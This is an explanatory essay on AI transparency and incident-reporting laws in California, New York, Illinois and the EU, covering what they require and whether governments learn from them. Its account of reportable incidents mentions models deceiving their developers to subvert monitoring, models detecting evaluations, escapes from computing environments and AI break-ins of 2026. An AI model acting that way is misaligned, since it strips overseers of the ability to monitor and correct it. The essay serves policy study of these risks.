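# What governments learn from AI transparency and incident-reporting rules

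## Why would a modest AI rule be worth having for what it teaches?

AI transparency and incident-reporting rules require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to tell the public or a government office how they handle catastrophic risks and what has gone wrong. The best-known American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act imposes related duties. SB 53 is modest. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns, but companies don't need the state's permission to train or release a model.

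People who agree that AI needs regulation disagree about whether a modest law is worth having. Critics say such laws make a dangerous race look supervised. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, warn that weak rules can "legitimize the AI industry's behavior" while companies carry on as before. They consider such rules as harmful as no regulation at all. They were criticizing a federal disclosure law that would stop states from going further, but they call disclosure itself necessary and urgent.

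Defenders of modest AI laws argue that they produce knowledge that later laws will need. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that any more ambitious regulation "will benefit from being designed and implemented by better-informed actors". Both lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, they want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while preparing to write good ones. In a separate piece, Bullock (2026) describes information-gathering powers, and the expertise that agencies gain by using them, as "foundational building blocks for future governance efforts".

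Some critics make a harsher form of the charge. They expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI able to outwit and outcompete humanity, to kill everyone unless governments forbid it. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, hold that policies which do not target superintelligence directly "will predictably fail at addressing these risks". They were writing about bans on new data centers, but their premise covers any policy of this kind. The essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that if a government shut down 5 percent of AI research, casualties would not fall by 5 percent, because the remaining research would lead to the same catastrophe slightly later.

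If that is right, a disclosure law does almost nothing to reduce the danger directly, and the case for it rests almost entirely on what governments learn from it. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* reaches roughly this conclusion. Its author, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, argues that weak rules cannot do much by themselves, but that published tests and protected whistleblowers make it more likely that frightening behavior comes to light while governments can still act. The author is glad when such rules pass but would rather spend effort on stronger ones.

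### The four steps of the argument

Stated carefully, the defenders' reply is a causal claim with four steps:

1. The rule produces information that would otherwise have stayed inside a company, or come out later or in a vaguer form.
2. The information reaches officials who have some power to act on it.
3. Those officials can understand it.
4. Later policy changes because of it.

The reply fails if any of its four steps fails. Governments learn nothing from an incident report that no company files, or from one that goes to an office where nobody can judge it. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of succeeding given that the earlier steps had succeeded, all four would succeed about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). We can check each step against what the rules have produced since 2024, especially in the AI break-ins of 2026, when AI models got into outside organizations' computer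 systems.

There is reason to doubt each of the expected benefits in advance, and some of the doubts come from people who favor the rules. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* points out that incident reporting depends on luck to produce information, because there may be no incident before the one that matters, or one may happen unnoticed. Requiring companies to publish and follow a safety plan may also lead them to write plans that commit them to nothing.

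Winter and Bullock themselves worry about delivery and understanding. They think that state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed, confidential reports securely and use them, and would rather have the federal government collect such reports while states only require publication. This is a problem for their side because the American laws in force are state laws. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly proposes pairing a federal transparency law with at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Bullock notes that the office's British counterpart receives ten times as much funding.

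A small AI law may make legislators less willing to pass a larger one, because they can say they already have rules. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* calls this "regulation fatigue" and contrasts it with the opposite hope, that a small law gets politicians used to regulating. The paper found little evidence for either effect. The most rigorous study it found was a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a large one, and the results were mixed. But both effects concern politicians' willingness to regulate. A law could inform later laws without making anyone more eager to pass them, so the lack of evidence about willingness barely affects the argument that a small law is worth having for what it teaches.

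A small case from Britain bears on whether information influences politicians. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay by the originator of a lobbying campaign at ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour's organization, accuses safety groups of inventing respectable alternatives to telling lawmakers plainly that AI may cause extinction. It cites as evidence 112 British lawmakers who backed the campaign. A critic replying to the essay looked up five signatories from the House of Commons and found that only one had given a speech on superintelligence. That speech discussed at length experiments by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for dangerous behavior. One speech is weak evidence, and the experiments were not the result of any law. Still, the plain talk and the technical findings seem to have worked together in this case, which would be surprising if they competed for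 a politician's attention.

These laws may also have a benefit that doesn't depend on officials learning anything. SB 53 makes companies legally answerable for keeping their own published commitments, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) acknowledges in an otherwise critical assessment.

### Why companies know more than governments

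SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the amount of computing used to train its models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on huge quantities of data. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. Familiar examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These companies are the first to learn what their models can do, because engineers discover a model's abilities by testing it after training rather than writing them in line by line. A developer may then use the model internally for some time before outsiders see it. The companies also publish less of their research than they once did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that voters and legislators cannot deliberate about a technology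 when even many experts have no idea what the companies are building. A badly informed public might demand harmful laws, or fail to demand one it needs.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, shows how much outsiders depend on the companies. Its account of how biological and cyber risks had changed over the preceding nine months relied largely on documents that the developers had chosen to publish. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The companies could therefore have withheld some of the best evidence available to the state's advisers.

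Companies may not know everything their models can do either. Bommasani and colleagues cite signs that models can often detect when they are being tested, and if so, tests may understate the danger. A disclosure rule can give governments information that companies already have, but it cannot reveal what companies haven't discovered unless it also gives them a reason to look.

### The evidence dilemma

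The case for acting on so little knowledge begins with the "evidence dilemma", a term Bommasani and colleagues take from the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late for any remedy. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious risk of acting too soon, which is that bad policy may become entrenched and remain in place even after better evidence arrives.

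Winter and Bullock illustrate the risk of acting early with California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run, though that run is only part of what a model costs. If the bill had become law, changing the $100 million threshold would have required another bill. Bommasani and colleagues give the tobacco industry as an example of the opposite risk. It suppressed independent research, which weakened the states' efforts to protect consumers.

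A rule that mainly produces evidence seems to offer a way out of the dilemma. It costs little if the danger proves small, and it helps the government see the danger if it proves large. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful events. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 aims to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for future policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes the habit of postponing transparency rules on the ground that they are not "evidence-based". The objection is a good one, because a legislature that waits for evidence before passing such a rule may never get the evidence, and so may never pass the rule.

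However, a disclosure law is also an early choice that can become hard to change. Its definitions determine which companies it covers and which events they must report, and a poor definition will keep producing poor evidence until someone amends it. Developers will keep training models while governments gather evidence. Whether the evidence is worth waiting for depends on how quickly it arrives and how much harm could happen first.

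### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's evidence-generating law followed the veto of an earlier bill. In 2024 the legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down, and created liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he refused in his veto message to settle for a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked three scholars to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

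Opinion was already moving toward disclosure. Within weeks of the veto, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who still disagreed about SB 1047 jointly recommended transparency, in a Foundation for American Innovation proposal, as the measure with the least downside and the best chance of wide support. The working group's final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no bill. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the report's recommendations mostly mirrored what Newsom had vetoed but notably lacked any serious discussion of liability. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 the next month, and his office presented the new version as drawing on the report. The Assembly committee called the rewritten bill "very light-touch".

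SB 53 is modest partly because of a theory about learning and partly because a stronger bill, SB 1047, had failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the turn to transparency as partly a response to the fight over that bill, and Winter and Bullock openly include political realism among their arguments. A suspicious reader may conclude that the theory was used to justify what could pass anyway. The theory could still be true, but this is a reason to judge it by results.

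The working group called its approach "trust but verify". Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies and outside experts check what they say. Commentators disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify the industry's claims, but that California must strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the law lacks verification and quotes Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". Two of the Carnegie writers have ties to organizations involved. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report and co-wrote the 2026 one, now works at Anthropic, and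 another co-writer has gone to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the incident reports. These ties make the writers' admission that the law is only a first step more credible, and are perhaps a reason to give their confidence in its design a little less weight.

### Statutory reports and voluntary disclosures

Developers already publish a good deal by choice, so the value of a law depends on what it adds. A statutory report is required by law, which sets what triggers the report and who receives it, and a company that stays silent breaks the law. With a voluntary disclosure, the company decides whether and when to disclose and how much to say, and it can stop. Statutory duties come in two kinds, which Winter and Bullock call transparency requirements, where the company must publish information, and reporting requirements, where it must inform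 an agency. Publication lets outside experts examine the material for free. Confidential reports can include details too sensitive to publish, but their usefulness then depends on the agency.

In practice, the line between what the law requires and what companies choose to do is less clear. Winter and Bullock observe that the state laws essentially require the kind of safety plan that frontier companies were already writing voluntarily. Companies can no longer quietly drop the practice. SB 53 also covers some voluntary statements. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law may therefore make a company's voluntary account of its own accident more reliable.

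When a company reveals an accident on its own initiative, the public learns something, but this supports the learning argument only if the law prompted the disclosure or made it more truthful. After the break-ins of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy work at LawAI, Winter and Bullock's institute, said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones, backed by a power to investigate serious incidents. By then, California's reporting law had been in force for months.

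## What must AI developers report, and who may read it?

SB 53 requires incident reports only for a narrow class of events. A frontier developer must tell Cal OES about any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models. The enacted text, which the AI-law database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.
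2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or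 user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

### What the definition leaves out

SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights, a loss of control or a materialized catastrophic risk only after real harm has occurred. If thieves copied the weights of a leading company's best model and nobody got hurt, the company would not have to tell the state. It also would not have to report an autonomous AI cyberattack that cost victims $400 million and injured no one, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A lawyer might argue that "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" covers smaller losses, but that reading is hard to defend because such a risk would seem to materialize only when a catastrophe occurs.

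Developers therefore have to report a near miss to the state only when it involves deception. The model must deceive its own developer, so tricking a customer or another company is not enough, and the deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. If a model escapes its computing environment through a badly configured network and hides nothing from the developer, the escape isn't reportable unless it injures someone or causes a catastrophe.

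The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the vaguest part of the definition. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase, or how a single episode could demonstrate one. It also does not define "loss of control." The developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and if it decides that the event does not, the state may never learn that the question arose.

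The reporting rules are narrow because models misbehave in small ways all the time, and an emergency office that received a report of each failure would struggle to find the serious ones. The high threshold also spares companies paperwork. But it means that the state learns about most dangers only after they have hurt people, even though the law's main benefit is supposed to be early knowledge.

The part of SB 53 that protects employees has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers theft of a model's weights even if the theft causes only property damage, and the model does not have to be a frontier model. The companies' duty to report depends on the narrower definition.

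### Does the law exempt tests?

Press accounts disagree about whether SB 53 requires developers to report incidents that happen during tests. The law's text mostly resolves this, because it excludes tests only in its clause on deception. If a developer lost control of a model during a test and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report it.

Even for deception, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a developer builds a test that tempts a model to disable its monitoring and lie about it, and the model does so, the developer need not file a report. If the model does the same thing during a test of its programming or hacking skills, the exclusion does not apply, because that test was not designed to elicit deception. The developer would then have to report the episode if it also showed materially increased catastrophic risk. *Frontier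 AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR, likewise applies the exclusion only to deception and only to tests meant to produce it.

This distinction is sensible because without it, companies might have to report their safety tests whenever the tests found something. The results can still become public, because a large frontier developer that runs such a test as part of its catastrophic-risk assessment must summarize the assessment and its results when it releases the model.

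### Deadlines, contents and penalties

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so an event that threatens lives but does not yet meet that definition triggers neither.

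The reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Counsel Stack, a legal research site, has the same list in its copy of the state code. The list does not include the cause of the incident, the technical records or what the company has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Cal OES must review the reports, but SB 53 gives it no power of its own to demand documents or inspect a company. An official reading a report that meets only the legal minimum could learn that something had gone wrong, but probably not what caused it.

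Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, including ones a developer has missed or withheld. Cal OES may review the public's reports but is not required to.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. These developers have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty for each violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

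### What companies publish and what they send in confidence

Incident reports are only one of the channels that SB 53 creates. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company:

- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous
- decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
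- protects the weights of unreleased models
- uses outside evaluators
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must publish a second document, the transparency report, by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report mainly contains basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed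 and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The public can learn about a danger from these documents before anyone gets hurt, which is mostly not true of the incident reports. But a company has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party for use. Giving it to outside testers does not count. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a transparency report on it.

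The law fills part of this gap with a confidential channel. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. SB 53 does not specify what an assessment must cover or how detailed the summary must be. Each company must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and must then follow that framework, so what the state receives depends largely on what the company promised to do. Still, this is the only channel in the law that can regularly inform officials about unreleased models, even when no accident has occurred.

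### Who may read the confidential material

Journalists and researchers cannot get the incident reports or internal-use summaries through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts both. The legislature said it did this because publishing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, but it prevents anyone outside government from checking whether officials have understood a report or noticed what is missing from it.

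Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports and reports from protected employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The internal-use summaries are not on the list of documents they may share. Another clause requires Cal OES to restrict access to "only personnel with a specific need to know". The law does not expressly forbid sharing a summary, and an official might argue that a federal AI tester needs to know, but a cautious official would probably not share it.

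This matters for the second step of the learning argument, in which information reaches officials who have some power to act on it. Suppose two companies reported in their summaries that models had gotten around their monitoring in the same quarter. Cal OES might be the only office in the country able to see the pattern. It mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. It would have no clear authority to show the summaries to the legislators who could change the law or to the federal specialists who could judge the danger.

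The yearly report to legislators will not help much with this either. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This duty does not cover internal-use summaries. Few companies train models this large, so a detailed account of an incident could easily identify the company involved, and Cal OES may have to leave out the details most useful to legislators.

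SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, starting by January 1, 2027. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. If that definition proves too narrow, someone outside this process will have to notice and persuade the legislature to change it.

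### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a law with broader reporting requirements. The original text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), published by the New York State Senate, covered several kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included the theft or escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. Companies would have had to report such events even if nobody had been hurt.

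Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and adopted California's four kinds of incident word for word.

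Lawmakers did win a faster deadline of 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls this a significant reversal of the governor's proposal, which had copied California's 15 days. New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, while California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company more room to investigate before reporting. New York will therefore receive reports sooner, and some may be false alarms. But the reports will cover far fewer kinds of event than the original text would have required.

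New York's law also avoids two of the obstacles in California's. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may send both internal-use summaries and incident reports to other government bodies. The office can also consider new reporting requirements by regulation, including for information gathered after an incident, so it might be able to fix some of the gaps without another vote of the legislature.

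Illinois came third, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law's formal name, combines California's definition with a 72-hour deadline. Companies must report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, so a report is less likely to go unread. But Illinois copied California's sharing list, which omits internal-use summaries.

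The main new requirement in Illinois is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditor may see unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part, and the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the company has met its publication duties and followed its own framework, but does not have to test the models. The audit covers incident handling only to the extent that the framework does.

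All three states may let companies satisfy the incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. California would not, so its officials could miss incidents reported only to the federal government. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if that rule also required comparable audits.

### The European Union

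The EU's rules cover more companies and more kinds of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Kodama and Chen put the usual threshold at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office "without undue delay", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 55*.

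The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of these thresholds are far below California's $1 billion or 50 people. The hypothetical $400 million cyberattack would almost certainly qualify as a serious incident.

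Companies can show compliance by signing the accompanying Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt. Signatories must also send updates on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. A European official should therefore learn much more from each report than a Californian official would. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

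The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so it may not cover an accident in a closed laboratory test of an unreleased model. The exemption is harder to apply when a supposedly closed test reaches real computers.

The table compares the incident-reporting rules as they stand in December 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice |
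|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
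| Recipient | Cal OES; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority | Office within the Department of Financial Services; same 24-hour rule | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general; same 24-hour rule | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from records requests; officials may share incident reports, but have no express power to share internal-use summaries | Exempt from records requests; officials may share both | Same as California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information under Article 78 |
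| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |

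California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026. The first yearly reports to legislators are due in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. The European duties are older, but the AI Office got its full investigation and enforcement powers only in August 2026, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

### Federal duties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not an accident had occurred. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the states later adopted the same threshold. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people deliberately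 tried to make a model do harm. These reports could have told officials about a dangerous model while it was still in training. None of the three state laws requires notice of a training run.

No general federal duty has replaced it. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly considered a mandatory government review of the most capable models. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Participating companies give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

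Officials with access to a model can learn things they couldn't learn from a written report, because they can test the model themselves and may find something its developer missed. But a company can decline to provide access, and testing a finished model reveals little about what went wrong inside the company during development.

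## When is information from a modest rule worth waiting for?

Incident reports and test results, even true and alarming ones, help a government only if they could lead it to act differently. Decision theorists measure this help as the value of information, which is the expected loss from the best choice the government could make without the information, minus the expected loss if it sees the information before choosing. An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by how likely each one is.

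Defenders of modest AI laws therefore need reports that could change a later law and that arrive before most of the harm occurs. Critics can accept that the reports are informative and still deny that they are worth the wait. A small example with invented numbers shows what each side has to assume.

### An invented example

Suppose a government thinks containment failures, in which an AI model gets out of its computing environment, are equally likely to be frequent or rare. Strict rules would leave society 10 units worse off in either case. Light rules would leave it 30 units worse off if failures are frequent, because of the damage, and no worse off if they are rare.

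Without more information, light rules have an expected loss of 15 (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0) and strict rules have a loss of 10, so the government should choose strict rules. It should switch to light rules only if it comes to think that the chance of frequent failures is below one in three, because at one in three the expected loss from light rules is also 10 (30 × 1/3).

Now add a narrow reporting duty that covers only failures causing grave harm. Before the government has to decide, this duty has a 5% chance of producing a report if failures are frequent and a 1% chance if they are rare. A report would raise the estimated chance of frequent failures from 50% to 83%, and the government would stay with strict rules. Usually, though, no report comes. By Bayes' rule, silence leaves the chance of frequent failures at

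(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49

and the government would stay with strict rules then too. It makes the same choice either way, so the narrow duty is worth 0.

A wide duty that also covers near misses does better. Suppose it has a 90% chance of producing a report if failures are frequent and a 20% chance if they are rare. The government gets a report 55% of the time, chooses strict rules and loses 10. The other 45% of the time it gets no report, and the chance that failures are frequent falls to 11%. It then chooses light rules and loses 3.33 on average. The expected loss is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 3.33 = 7, so the wide duty is worth 3. Perfect knowledge would be worth 5, because the government would choose strict rules only in the half of cases that need them.

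If a government already plans to be strict, an alarming report only confirms its choice. The absence of such a report can change the decision, because the government benefits from learning when it can safely relax. But the absence of a report is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous situation would very probably have produced one.

The same arithmetic quantifies the critics' charge of false comfort. If officials with the narrow duty mistake a quiet period for good news and choose light rules, their expected loss is 14.55, compared with 10 if they had no reporting law. Free information cannot make a decision worse, on average, for someone who interprets it correctly. But misreading it raises these officials' expected loss by 4.55, which is more than the wide duty would have reduced it.

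A wider duty is not always more useful. If trivial faults triggered so many reports that the wide duty produced one 80% of the time even when failures were rare, the absence of a report would lower the chance of frequent failures only to one in three. The duty would then be worth nothing, and somebody would still have to read the reports.

### The cost of waiting

So far the signal has arrived at once. Suppose instead that the government lives under light rules while it waits for the wide duty's signal, and that the wait takes up a fraction *d* of the period the decision covers. It loses at a rate of 15 during the wait and 7 afterwards, so its expected loss is

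15*d* + 7(1 − *d*) = 7 + 8*d*

This beats imposing strict rules now only if *d* is below 0.375. If the decision matters for eight years, the government has to get its answer in less than three years.

The formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily and that the government can still change course at the end of the wait. If one early failure could do permanent damage, the acceptable wait is shorter and may be zero.

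A government might also impose strict rules and the wide duty together, and relax the rules if no reports come. Its expected loss would then be 10*d* + 7(1 − *d*), or 7 + 3*d*, which is below 10 as long as the signal arrives before the period ends. On these numbers, a government that starts at even odds should never wait under light rules if it can wait under strict ones. This weakens the case for passing a modest law purely to gather evidence, because a strict law can gather evidence too.

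Defenders of modest rules can reply that strict laws are hard to repeal. If a government could not relax its rules, evidence that the risks are low would be of no use to it. Having few incidents under strict rules is also ambiguous, since it may mean only that the rules are working. And strict rules may not be politically possible. California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. In that case, the state would have faced the risks of light regulation anyway, and anything it learned from SB 53 was a gain.

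### Why people with different starting beliefs disagree

Suppose the government initially believes there is a 20% chance that failures are frequent. Light rules are the best choice at first, with an expected loss of 6. The wide duty is worth 2.0 because a report would raise the chance to 53%, and the government would then adopt strict rules. The narrow duty has less than a 2% chance of producing a report, but it is still worth 0.12 because the government would change its choice if it received one.

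This government also loses nothing by waiting, because it would have chosen light rules anyway. For a government that starts by putting the chance of frequent failures at 70%, the wide duty is worth only 1, and waiting under light rules is worthwhile only if the signal arrives within the first 8% of the period. At 90%, even the wide duty is worth nothing, because silence would still leave that chance at 53%.

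The table gives the value of each source of information when it arrives at once.

| | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice without a signal | Light rules (loses 6) | Strict rules (loses 10) | Strict rules (loses 10) |
| Value of the narrow duty | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the wide duty | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Value of perfect knowledge | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

People can therefore agree about what a reporting law will reveal and still disagree about whether to support it. Someone who thinks serious failures are unlikely can regard the law as an undemanding way to get warning of them, while someone who is almost sure they will happen sees only a delay to stronger rules.

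The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. Leahy and Alfour would reject a loss of 30 as too low, because they have human extinction in mind. If the loss from frequent failures were 1,000, light rules would be best only when the chance of frequent failures was below 1%. A government starting at even odds would need three silent periods in a row under the wide duty to bring the chance that low, assuming the periods were independent. A pessimist may doubt that there is time for three. Under the narrow duty, justifying lighter rules would take 17 silent periods, even with the original loss of 30.

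So a modest law is worth most to people who are unsure, would change their minds, and expect to have time to act. Its reporting duty also has to catch most of what goes wrong without burying the serious cases among minor ones. Other industries have tried to write such duties, and some have done much better than others.

### Near misses in aviation

The best-known reporting system in any safety-critical industry collects near misses. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and medicine, to find features that might suit AI. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, and an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A reporting duty that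 starts only when somebody gets hurt, as most American state duties on AI do, therefore leaves most of the evidence unreported.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected such evidence since 1975. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, and removes details that would identify the person reporting. With some exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute much of the system's success to these guarantees and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

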